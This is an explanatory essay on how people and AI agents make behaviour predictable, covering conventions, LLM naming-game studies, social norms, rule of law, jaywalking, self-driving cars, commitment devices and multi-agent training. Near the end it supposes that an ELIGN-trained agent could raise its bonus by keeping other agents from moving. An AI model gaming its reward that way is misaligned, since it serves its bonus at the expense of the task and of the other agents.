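In *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, Roesel (2017) tried to isolate the long-run effect of Sweden's switch to driving on the right. He matched Sweden with other European countries on their accident figures after 1967, when they all drove on the right, then compared their figures before the switch. He estimated that driving on the right cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30%, and that switching earlier would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. The estimate holds only if nothing else made Sweden's roads unusually dangerous before 1967. But it is better evidence than a comparison of two years, because it allows for trends that Sweden shared with similar countries.

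About two months after the change, a poll found 57% in favour of it and 20% against. Baldwin thought this might be mere acceptance of the inevitable. Lewis's fifth clause would also lead one to expect it, since once everyone else keeps right, even someone who voted against the change prefers to keep right. Approval after the fact is therefore weak evidence that people would have consented beforehand. But the 1955 vote doesn't show that Swedes thought the left was better in itself, because opponents had warned of huge costs and a bloodbath during the transition. Either way, no driver could safely opt out of the result.

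The cost of switching to driving on the right rose steeply while Sweden waited. Officials put it at 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946, 215 million in 1959 and over 600 million by 1967. Inflation presumably explains some of the increase, but the country also had far more traffic by then. Just over half of the final sum went on adapting buses, trams and other vehicles. The government raised almost all of the money through a special tax on vehicles, so drivers who had voted against the change helped to pay for it.

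### Conventions that favour one side

Both drivers in the driving-side game do equally well whichever convention they follow. In other games, everyone wants to coordinate but people prefer different outcomes. Suppose Maria and Jonas have dinner together every week. Maria prefers Luigi's and Jonas prefers Fabio's, but both would rather eat together at either restaurant than eat alone.

| | Jonas goes to Luigi's | Jonas goes to Fabio's |
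|---|---|---|
| **Maria goes to Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Maria goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If Maria and Jonas get into the habit of going to Luigi's, she gets a payoff of 2 every week and he gets 1. Jonas would get 0 if he went to Fabio's alone, so he prefers to follow the habit. It can therefore favour Maria for decades without her ever threatening or deceiving him, but his preference for following it doesn't make it fair.

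Jonas would not benefit if they stopped being predictable. Suppose each goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time, choosing independently, which is the only pattern of random choices that neither would want to change alone. They meet on only four evenings in nine and average two-thirds of a point each, so Jonas does worse than if he always gave way. If they take turns, or toss a coin that both can see, they always meet and average 1.5 points each. An outsider who can't see the coin couldn't predict which restaurant they would choose, but the two of them could still predict each other perfectly.

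Lewis's third clause excludes games in which preferences differ too much, but a pattern that favours one side can last even if it doesn't meet his definition. Sugden argues that conventions of property don't meet the fourth clause either. If fighting over a thing would harm people more than the thing is worth to them, they may settle on the rule that whoever holds it keeps it. Each person has a reason to follow the rule, but would prefer that others give way to them even when the others hold the thing.

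A convention can also persist after it has stopped being useful to anyone. If Roesel's estimate is right, driving on the left was causing hundreds of deaths a year in Sweden. The convention lasted because abandoning it required everyone to switch at once. Burge adds that "inertia, superstition, and ignorance" help to keep conventions stable; people who don't know there is an alternative are unlikely to campaign for it.

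### Conventions among language models

Conventions can also form among AI systems. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, created groups of 24 agents, all running on the same large language model, and had random pairs play a naming game. Each agent picked one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents saw only a record of their own last five games, and their instructions did not mention a group.

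The researchers tested four models, and in every case the whole group came to use a single letter. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In a version with two letters, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4% of the time after it succeeded and switched 97.3% of the time after it failed.

The groups did not settle on all letters equally often, even when new agents had no measurable preference. Given a choice between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from half. By their third game they picked it about 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After two failures, agents that had played M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. As more agents used M, choosing M succeeded more often and its lead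 grew. Testing individual agents before they had played would not have revealed this bias.

The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched to that letter. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was already using. The 2% figure, one agent in a group of 48, came from a test with a shorter memory and a different time limit, so the two extremes aren't strictly comparable. Controlled experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25%. The ordinary agents gained by matching their partners at each step, so a few agents that never switched could change the group's convention without changing anyone's incentives.

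Critics argued that such results can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model reproduces patterns from its training data. They also considered it trivial that a model would pick the same word again under the game's rules. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that these rules are standard in research on conventions, and that the main findings were the collective bias and the tipping points. The original experiments also found biased agreement when random strings of characters replaced the letters, so simple recall of familiar names is a less likely explanation. But any agent in these groups could meet any other, which is rarely true of people. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends the game to networks, using statistical models of the agents' choices.

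People and language models seem to form conventions less easily with each other than among themselves. In two experiments, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of AI systems and mixed pairs in a task where partners described things to each other. The human pairs and the AI pairs developed shared ways of describing things, but the mixed pairs did not. Prompting the AI to write more like a person made the mixed pairs' descriptions about as short as those of human pairs, but the mixed pairs still shared fewer words and made more mistakes.

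*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the proportion of AI agents in larger groups playing a similar game. Consensus did not rise or fall steadily as that proportion grew. The AI agents also affected whose expressions the group adopted and what those expressions meant. Participants in the second experiment with pairs couldn't reliably tell when their partner was an AI, so a person in such a group may not know who is shaping its conventions.

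## Social norms and laws that make behaviour regular by pressure

A social norm is a rule that people follow mainly because others follow it and would think badly of them for breaking it. Such a rule can make behaviour regular even when people would sometimes rather do something else. Someone at the back of a long queue could save ten minutes by pushing in at the front, but they wait mainly because other people are waiting and would disapprove. This differs from the case of a driver who keeps right because everyone else does, and who has no reason to want an exception.

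### What others do and what they think is right

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow a norm if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it too (a normative expectation). How many others are "enough" varies by person and by norm. People may also believe that others will punish them for breaking the norm.

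Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, contrasts norms with conventions. People follow conventions out of immediate self-interest, while following a norm often means giving something up, such as by paying dues one could dodge. Moral rules differ from both because people who hold them don't make exceptions when others break them. Someone can reasonably excuse not paying dues by saying that nobody else pays, but a soldier can't excuse killing prisoners by saying that all the other soldiers did it.

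Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's opinions, so a norm can survive when few people privately support it. In a 1972 study, all the landlords interviewed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Landlords who acted on that guess might have turned couples away without objecting to them. Bicchieri reports that people's own beliefs about honesty tend not to match their behaviour, while their beliefs about what their group approves of match it more reliably. Asking people what they think their group approves of therefore helps to forecast what they will do.

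A norm can also exist without producing the behaviour it requires. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described starving hunters among the Ik of Uganda who hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. Later researchers disputed much of Turnbull's account, but hunters who behaved this way would have had no reason to hide unless they felt bound to share.

Bicchieri uses game theory to show what a norm changes. Suppose two flatmates both like a clean kitchen, but each would rather leave the washing-up to the other. The table ranks the outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), with the first flatmate's ranking listed first.

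| Who washes up | Without a norm | With a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Only the first | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Only the second | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Without a norm, each flatmate does better by skipping the washing-up, whatever the other does. A norm can change this so that each prefers to wash up if the other does, and to skip it otherwise. This resembles choosing which side of the road to drive on, because if both wash up, or neither does, neither flatmate would want to change alone. If we treat each flatmate's ranking of the outcomes as numerical payoffs, washing up is the better choice whenever a flatmate thinks the other is more likely than not to do it.

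Because norms depend on what people expect of one another, a norm can hold for years and then collapse quickly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a large group of thieves moves into an honest community. People stop expecting honesty from one another and lose their reason to be honest themselves. A forecaster who had watched the community only in its honest years would have no warning of the change.

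The flatmates now prefer to conform, but their new rankings don't show why. Fear of gossip, ridicule or exclusion is part of the reason. But people often follow norms even when nobody could catch them breaking one. Punishing others also takes effort, so it's unclear why anyone would bother when they could leave it to someone else. Bicchieri answers that people learn norms as default rules and apply them without much thought until the downside becomes obvious.

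The washing-up norm leaves both flatmates better off even by their original rankings, since each gets 2 instead of 1. Other norms don't benefit the people who follow them. Bicchieri points out that norms of honour killing don't seem to provide any collective good, and corruption can persist even when it brings a society close to collapse.

### The sense of should

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) offer another explanation in *The sense of should* of why people conform when nobody rewards or punishes them. They start from Adam Smith's observation that people want to deserve approval as well as receive it. They define a "sense of should" as a felt obligation to do what others expect, for example to wait until the end of a lecture to go to the toilet.

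Their argument begins with the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of an adult's total at rest. Signals between neurons account for about 13% of the whole body's use. According to a family of theories called predictive processing, brains save energy by predicting incoming signals and passing on only what they failed to predict. On this view, surprises use energy, so brains use more in unpredictable surroundings than in predictable ones. The researchers also cite an experiment in which warning rats before each electric shock halved the size and number of their ulcers, even when the rats couldn't escape. This suggests that predictability matters to the body, although ulcers don't measure energy use.

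The next step concerns two people, Amelia and Bob. If Amelia does something Bob didn't expect, he may change his picture of her and then change how he behaves. If she can't foresee that change, he becomes harder for her to predict, which costs her energy. The model summarises this as

Amelia's error in predicting Bob ∝ |what Amelia does − what Bob predicted she would do|

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The model treats behaviour as a list of features that are each present or absent. If Bob expects Amelia to arrive at seven, bring wine and stay for dinner, and she arrives at seven without wine and leaves early, she has departed from his prediction on two features. With experience she comes to feel uneasy about such departures before she makes them, and this unease is the sense of should. Nobody has to intend to punish her.

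Amelia can't see Bob's expectations directly. She can guess them from what he or other people expected before, then act and see whether his reaction surprises her. She must sometimes guess wrong to learn what he expects. Theriault and colleagues hold that people alternate between learning through such mistakes and "coasting" on what they already know. The researchers also use this idea to answer the dark-room objection.

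The argument has some weaknesses, several of which the researchers acknowledge. They don't know how prediction error translates into energy use. Demanding mental tasks barely raise the brain's overall energy use, so the energy saved by passing the salt may be tiny, although they suggest that the important differences could be local to parts of the brain. Surprising Bob also doesn't make him unpredictable if Amelia knows exactly how he will react. And if she always does what others expect, she may become a "doormat" and neglect her own needs.

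Bicchieri's distinction raises another difficulty, because the formula refers to what Bob predicts, regardless of what he thinks Amelia should do. If she is always late, he will predict that she'll be late and be surprised if she arrives on time. The formula then implies that she will feel some pressure to be late, which people rarely do. Theriault and colleagues could reply that Bob is easy to predict when he is pleased, but then his approval matters as well as his surprise.

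In their comment *The epistemic value of conformity*, Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021) discuss how the sense of should could help to create order that nobody planned, but describe it as intrinsically fragile. They call it an epistemic motivation, meaning one that concerns what people can know or predict. They also touch on the "broken windows" effect, in which visible signs of rule-breaking encourage more of it. A person who conforms to keep others predictable has little reason to continue once others have become unpredictable anyway, so this motive may weaken just when a norm most needs support.

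Little direct evidence supports the energy argument. *Distinctive Roles of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Subregions in Strategic Conformity*, a brain study, examined people paired with partners of higher status. Telling them whether their choices would be public or private produced no additional brain activity. The researchers suggest that people may conform to superiors without using extra metabolic energy, but the lack of additional activity does not show that conforming saves energy.

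In *Our brains use morality to save energy*, Theriault-Brown, the psychologist who led the 2021 paper, extends the idea to people who die for a cause. He suggests that if they gave up their deepest principles, their brains would have to rebuild their whole model of who they are. The 2021 paper had set moral obligation aside, and the extension is harder to defend because dying doesn't save energy. At most, it could explain why betraying a principle feels unbearable.

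More recent work by Theriault and others presents the sense of "should" as a means of control. *I Know I Should*, by Leibo, Levine and colleagues, summarises this view as the idea that people who want to direct others must also let others direct them. By settling into a predictable pattern with a partner, a person learns how the partner responds and can then influence the partner's behaviour.

### Scripts that people share and scripts that others impose

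Theriault and colleagues call this control non-coercive because it doesn't force anyone to do anything in particular. But some people have much more say than others over what a group expects. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, 2025) analyses this inequality using active inference. It describes people as following scripts, or shared patterns of what to do and what comes next. In a North American restaurant, for example, diners wait for a seat, read the menu, order, eat, pay and leave a tip. Staff and diners can therefore predict one another even if they have never met.

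In this theory, the probability that someone chooses a plan is proportional to

exp(−G + D)

G is the plan's expected surprise minus its expected information gain, as in the foraging example earlier, so a lower G is better. D is the extra pull of what others expect. Suppose a driver meets a red light at an empty junction at night. If G is 1 for driving on and 2 for waiting, and D is zero for both, the driver waits 27% of the time. If the norm adds a D of 3 to waiting, the driver waits 88% of the time, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.84 to 0.53 bits. According to *Regimes of Expectations*, people learn this pull by looking for cues about how to behave when they are unsure what kind of place they are in, and then acting on those cues.

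Albarracin and colleagues distinguish scripts that people follow relatively aware of their implications from coercive scripts, which often don't serve the people who follow them. They add that most cases probably mix the two. They also argue that scripts tend to make existing power look natural, and that powerful people can reduce their own uncertainty while increasing everyone else's.

One sign of power, on this account, is that other people's beliefs move further than one's own. Suppose two colleagues must agree on how likely a project is to succeed. The manager starts at 90%, the assistant starts at 30%, and both end at 85%. The distance each has moved can be measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a final set of probabilities with the starting set. For the manager it is

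0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.10) ≈ 0.02 bits

The same calculation for the assistant, with starting probabilities of 30% and 70%, gives about 0.94 bits, roughly 50 times as much. The measure doesn't show whether the assistant deferred to the manager's authority or learned from the manager, who may have known more about the project.

The distinction between shared and coercive scripts is also less clear than it looks, because it combines whether people understand a script with whether they benefit from it. An employee may understand that a dress code serves only the employer and follow it to keep the job, while a child may benefit from a rule about crossing roads without understanding it. People's awareness of a script therefore doesn't determine whether it is fair or harmful.

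### Law that lets people plan

Social norms rarely have a known author or starting date, and nobody can simply repeal one. A legislature can change a law on a chosen day, as Sweden's did when it switched traffic to the right side of the road, and can send officials to enforce it. People subject to that power also need to be able to predict how the officials will act.

The economist Friedrich Hayek centred his case for the rule of law in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) on predictable government. He argued that a government should act only under rules fixed and announced in advance, so that people can foresee when it will use force and plan around it. He compared this to putting up signposts instead of ordering people which road to take. A driver who knows the speed limit can avoid a fine and still go anywhere. If each police officer decided case by case what counted as too fast, the driver would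 have to guess which speeds were safe from a fine.

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king who fails in eight ways to make law, and drew eight requirements from these failures. Rules should be general, public, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable. They should apply to future conduct, not past conduct, and officials should enforce them as written. This last requirement constrains the government as well as its citizens. Fuller thought that governments with evil aims would find these standards hard to meet.

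Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, was less hopeful. In his 1977 essay *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue*, he agreed that stable, public law helps people to plan and respects their ability to do so. But he compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which helps the owner cut whatever they want to cut. He argued that an undemocratic state that practised racial segregation and religious persecution could in principle meet the standard better than Western democracies do. For example, clear rules for a segregated bus would let passengers predict where the driver would make them sit.

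Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer predictable law to arbitrary power, but it can't justify any particular law. A general rule can still affect people unequally. A ban on crossing the road between junctions applies to everyone, but it mostly burdens people who walk.

### How jaywalking became an offence

Early in the twentieth century, people in American cities crossed streets wherever they liked, and children played in them. The historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) how this changed. As cars killed more and more pedestrians, many residents blamed drivers and their speed. In 1923 over 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a rule requiring every car to have a device limiting it to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

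Norton told the Los Angeles Times in 2018 that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States only because car manufacturers lobbied hard for it in the early 1920s. They largely wanted to prevent strict speed limits and other rules that might have hurt sales. The campaign used social pressure as well as law. A "jay" was a country bumpkin who didn't know how to behave in a city. When Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, a leader of the local automobile club argued that ridicule would be the best way to enforce them.

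Brad Templeton, who has worked on robots at Google and Starship, gives a milder account in *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*. He credits the car industry with only "some encouragement" and says jaywalking isn't usually illegal even in the United States. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because many states require pedestrians to give way outside crosswalks but don't ban crossing there. Some cities add their own bans.

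Cities could have made the streets more predictable by regulating either drivers or pedestrians. Speed limiters would have made cars easier for pedestrians to avoid. Crossing rules instead made pedestrians easier for drivers to anticipate. These rules may have saved lives once fast traffic filled the streets, but pedestrians gave up much of the street, while drivers could still go fast and manufacturers kept their sales.

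### Andrew Ng, Rodney Brooks and the self-driving car

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her, but federal investigators later found that its designers hadn't programmed the software to account for pedestrians who crossed outside crosswalks.

A few months later a reporter asked the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, whose venture fund had invested in the self-driving company Drive.AI, whether self-driving cars could cope with someone on a pogo stick. Ng replied that, instead of building AI to solve that problem, developers should work with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate". He told the Los Angeles Times that people had always adapted to new transport, learning not to stand in front of trains and to drive carefully near school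 buses because children might run out.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that developers had promised self-driving cars would eliminate road deaths on existing streets, but Ng now seemed to be making this depend on retraining everyone else. If people would change their behaviour on request, Brooks wrote, the government could ask them to stop driving drunk and prevent half of American road deaths at once. Drunk driving is already illegal, and people still do it. Brooks also noted that railways with driverless trains usually keep people off the tracks with walls and doors. The psychologist Gary Marcus similarly said that if self-driving cars were safe only when kept apart from people, trains already served that purpose.

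Ng was right that people adapt to new vehicles, and some adaptation helps both sides. Templeton describes a pedestrian who plans to cross behind a passing car, but the driver stops and waves them across in front. Both lose time because neither can predict the other. Templeton argues that if cars braked whenever someone stepped into the road, streets would be slow and chaotic, which most pedestrians wouldn't want either, since many also travel by car. The same Los Angeles Times article reported one entrepreneur's view that German road-safety campaigns had helped cut annual pedestrian deaths from over 6,000 in 1970 to under 500 in 2016. However, cars, roads and emergency medicine also changed a great deal in those years.

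Ng's proposal also raises the harder question of who should have to adapt. Pedestrians hadn't chosen to share the road with test cars, and the proposal would have asked them to change their behaviour so that companies could start selling rides sooner. Pedestrians might eventually have gained from safer streets, but the developers would have gained first. Uber and Waymo, Google's sister company, said at the time that they aimed to build cars that could handle the world as it was. Waymo has since carried paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities.

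### States and cities relax the rules

Since Ng made his suggestion, several American states and cities have relaxed their rules on jaywalking. In 2021, Virginia barred police from stopping people solely for jaywalking. Since 2023, police in California may stop a pedestrian for jaywalking only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. Waymo's cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles therefore share the streets with pedestrians who can legally be less predictable than before.

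New York City legalised crossing outside crosswalks and against the lights in 2024. New Yorkers had long done both, and few received a ticket. In 2023 over 90% of the tickets went to Black and Latino people, who make up about half the city's population. The old ban was poor law by Fuller's standard, because officials didn't enforce it as written and pedestrians couldn't tell when it would apply. The new law still requires people who cross outside a crosswalk to give way to traffic, so drivers keep the rule they most rely on. Police officers can no longer choose whom to fine for crossing.

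## Promises, commitments and signals

Most of the pedestrians who lost the freedom to cross American streets where they liked hadn't asked for the change, but people also choose to become more predictable. A builder who signs a contract to finish a house by June gives up the chance to take a better job in May in exchange for the customer's business.

### How giving up an option can help

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, the buyer can't credibly refuse to go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000.

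Suppose the seller would accept anything over $15,000, and can ask for either $16,000 or $19,000. The table lists the branches of the game tree, with the buyer's gain in dollars first.

| Buyer's first move | Seller's price | If the buyer pays | If the buyer walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 19,000 | 1,000, 4,000 | 0, 0 |
| No bet | 16,000 | 4,000, 1,000 | 0, 0 |
| Bet | 19,000 | −4,000, 4,000 | 0, 0 |
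| Bet | 16,000 | 4,000, 1,000 | 0, 0 |

We can solve a game like this by starting from the last move. Without the bet, the buyer would pay $19,000, because a gain of $1,000 is better than nothing, so the seller asks for $19,000. With the bet, the buyer would refuse that price, so the seller asks for $16,000. The buyer gains $3,000 by making one of their own options worse, and never has to pay the $5,000.

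The bet has to be large enough. A bet of $1,500 would rule out paying $19,000 but not $18,000, which would still leave the buyer $500 better off. The seller must also know about the bet and be unable to undo it. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The seller might also commit to $19,000 first. If each side commits before hearing from the other, there is no sale.

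The buyer's $3,000 comes entirely from the seller. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Someone may therefore choose to be predictable in order to control someone else.

Other commitments benefit both sides. Suppose a baker wants to borrow $100 for an oven that will bring in $150, and offers to repay $110. If nobody can make the baker repay, the baker does better by keeping all $150 than by repaying and keeping $40. A lender who foresees this won't lend, and neither gains. If the lender can sue, the baker will repay, leaving the baker with $40 and the lender with a $10 profit. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow.

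Most game theorists of the 1950s studied what groups could achieve by cooperating, and assumed that people could make binding commitments. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) credits Schelling with showing them how much depends on whether people can make such commitments.

### What binds someone to a promise

Promises, contracts and deposits differ in what a person stands to lose and who can let them off.

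| | What is at stake | Who can release the person | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Trust and reputation | Whoever received the promise | Reproach, and less trust next time |
| Contract | Money that a court can award | The other party | Usually compensation |
| Deposit | Money or goods already handed over | Whoever holds the deposit, if the terms allow it | The person loses the deposit |

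A commuter who takes the same train every day is predictable, but wrongs nobody by staying home. If the commuter promises to meet a friend on the train, they owe it to the friend to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people owe this kind of duty only to those they have promised, and that nobody has to make a promise.

Philosophers disagree about where the duty to keep a promise comes from. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes one group who derive it from the rules of a useful or fair social practice, and another who think that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. A further view, also set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people simply have the power to bind themselves. Suppose Ben promises to help Anna move house, and Anna doesn't believe him. He has raised no expectation, so disappointed expectations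 can't easily explain why he should still turn up. If he has the power to bind himself, he is bound whether or not she believes him.

A contract adds a financial cost to breaking a promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law*, courts normally award roughly what the promised performance was worth to the other party. If a painter agrees to do a job for $1,000 and pulls out, and the cheapest replacement charges $1,300, the painter owes the customer $300. A painter who cares only about money can therefore be expected to do the job unless someone else offers more than $1,300 for the same amount of work.

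People can sometimes enforce an agreement without a court by splitting it into small steps. In another of Schelling's examples, two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, and each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they instead give $10,000 at a time, whoever cheats saves $10,000 and loses the rest of the deal.

### Savings accounts with a lock

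People also bind themselves against their own later wishes. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a savings account at a rural bank in the Philippines that only restricted withdrawals. Clients chose a date or an amount and couldn't take their money out until they reached it. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one and didn't require deposits. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current or former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, and 202 opened one.

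After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to be offered the locked account, including people who turned it down, than in a group that received no visit. This difference was about 82% of the first group's average starting savings. Another group was visited and encouraged to save in their ordinary accounts. Savings rose more in the locked-account group than in this one, but the difference was not statistically significant, so some of the benefit may have come from the encouragement.

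The average also does not show how few people used the account. Half of those who opened one never deposited anything after the first 100 pesos. Of the 62 clients who had chosen a target amount, only six reached it within the year, and the rest could not withdraw their deposits.

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found clearer evidence of harm at another Philippine bank. The study involved 913 people, half of whom were offered an account that committed them to regular deposits. Those who opened one chose their own schedule and a penalty that would go to charity if they fell behind. Average savings rose by 429 pesos among those offered the account, nearly three times the effect of a withdrawal lock like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested. But 55% of those who opened the account defaulted, so a forecast based on the contracts they signed would have been wrong for most of them.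 Those who defaulted lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

John's explanation is that many clients chose penalties that were too small. Suppose a client would pay up to 400 pesos to avoid the weekly deposits once they are due. A penalty of 500 pesos would keep the client saving, without their ever having to pay it. With a penalty of 200 pesos, the client would stop saving and lose the 200 pesos as well. A client who slightly misjudges their own willpower can therefore choose a penalty that leaves them worse off than having no contract.

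Bad luck is a less likely explanation for the defaults. Illness and lost jobs would have spread them over the following months, but most clients either completed their plan or stopped right after the opening deposit. Clients who seemed more aware of their self-control problems were also less likely to open an account, and those who did open one chose higher penalties.

Failure is common in other studies too. *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (Branch and Mosenkis, 2022) singles out an exception, a study of workers in India who set themselves daily output targets and lost half their pay per unit if they missed them. They met the targets 97% of the time. The workers seem to have chosen modest targets to stop themselves from going home early, and Branch and Mosenkis suggest that commitments may be better at maintaining good habits than at getting people to achieve more.

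A commitment can also work without a penalty. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, recruited 1,232 men at high risk of HIV from bars in Zomba, Malawi, where testing is free and clinics rarely make appointments. Some could book a test at a time they chose, with a phone reminder. Others could stake $1.38, about half a day's income, on getting tested within two months. The offer of an appointment raised the testing rate by 16 percentage points, from 11%, and the offer of a stake raised it by 8 points. Among men who staked money without an appointment, 64% lost it. Reminders explain only part of the appointments' effect, because two-thirds of the men who got a reminder and a test came on the exact day they had booked.

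### Moving so that others can coordinate

People often make themselves predictable by how they move, without staking or promising anything. In *Making oneself predictable*, Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues (2011) asked pairs of people to coordinate key presses without continuous information about what the other was doing. The less a pair's timing varied, the better they coordinated. This link disappeared when two people did the task side by side without trying to coordinate.

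Steadiness helps even if neither partner gets better at predicting the other. Suppose each partner's timing varies independently, with a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds. The gap between their presses then has a standard deviation of √(60² + 60²), or about 85 milliseconds. If both reduce their own variation to 30 milliseconds, the gap's standard deviation falls to about 42 milliseconds.

In a later experiment, reported in *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability*, Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues found that people moved faster and less variably when they couldn't see their partner, and coordinated just as accurately as when they could. Acting together may also create a feeling of obligation. Experiments reported in the symposium by Leibo and colleagues suggest that partners keep going partly to avoid disappointing each other, even when their interests differ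 somewhat.

Steady movement does little to help a partner who doesn't know what the other person is trying to do. The roboticist Anca Dragan and her colleagues distinguish predictable motion, which is what someone who knows a robot's goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets someone who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. Suppose a robot is about to pick up one of two cups, and an observer thinks each equally likely. If the arm moves almost straight ahead, on a path 1.2 times as likely for the right-hand cup as for the left, the observer will put the chance of the right-hand cup at 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. If the arm swings wide to the right, on a path nine times as likely for the right-hand cup as for the left, the chance rises to 90%. The wide swing is more legible but less predictable, because someone who knew the goal would expect the direct route.

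*Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) simulates a similar trade-off using active inference. Two agents in a small maze must press the same button together, either red or blue. The leader knows which colour is right, but the follower has to infer it from the leader's movements. The leader can reach either button in three moves through a central corridor, but the first two moves are the same for both, so a follower who starts out thinking the colours equally likely would learn nothing from them. The route around the edge takes five moves, but the follower can start to infer the colour from the first.

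In the model, each agent tries to complete the task efficiently and to help the other agent infer the goal. In the simulation, the leader takes the longer route to make its intention clear. When neither agent starts with a strong preference, they settle on a colour by watching each other. However, the agents are designed to want the same outcome. If their interests differed, the same clear signals could lead a follower to a button that suits only the leader.

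In ELIGN, a training method for groups of AI agents, each agent earns a bonus for doing what its neighbours expect. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, describe the problem with agents that must spread out over several locations but can see only part of the map. Without some way to anticipate one another, two agents often head for the same place. Ideally, the bonus for agent i would be

−(1/n) × Σ |what i observes next − what agent j predicted i would observe|

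where n is the number of agents within i's view, counting itself, and the sum runs over all of them. If three predictions miss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the bonus is −0.2, and a perfect match gives zero. An agent has no access to its neighbours' predictions, so in practice it estimates them with its own model, using only what both can see. The training method then adds the bonus, multiplied by a small weight, to the reward for the task itself.

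In a task with three agents and three locations, one version of ELIGN scored about 156 on average, compared with 139 for agents that received only the task reward. In another task, where the agents had different abilities, the scores were 292 and 284, a difference well within the margin of error. For competitive games, Ma and colleagues reversed the formula so agents earned more by surprising their opponents. This version did best in all but one of the competitive tasks.

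An agent trained with ELIGN gains by fitting its own behaviour to others' forecasts, and the leader in the maze changes its own route, unlike a forecaster that gains by making other people's behaviour more regular. But an ELIGN agent's next observation can include the positions of other agents, so in principle it could also raise its bonus by keeping them from moving around. The task reward discourages this only where it would interfere with the task.

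### Commitments made in need, unread or for a changed self

People sometimes bind themselves because they urgently need what the other party offers. DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) studied pawnshop borrowers in Mexico City in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*. A standard pawn loan there is 70% of the value of the borrower's gold, at 7% interest a month for three months. On a loan of $70 against $100 of gold, the lender makes about $16 if the borrower repays on the last day and $30 if the borrower defaults and loses the gold, so the pawnbroker, unlike the baker's lender, gains more when the agreement isn't kept. Borrowers in the study estimated their chance of getting their gold back at 92% on average, but 44% of loans ended in default.

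The researchers randomly assigned about 4,500 borrowers to the standard loan, a loan with three monthly instalments and a small fee for late payment, or a choice between the two. Compulsory instalments cut defaults by 17.5% and borrowers' costs by 19%. Only 11% of those with a choice took the instalments, and the researchers found no sign that they were the ones who stood to gain most. They estimate that instalments reduced the lender's profit by 12 to 19% per borrower, which helps explain why pawnshops didn't offer them. People's choices about binding themselves are weak evidence of what is good for them, since many of John's clients accepted a commitment that hurt them and most borrowers offered the choice here turned down one that would have saved them money.

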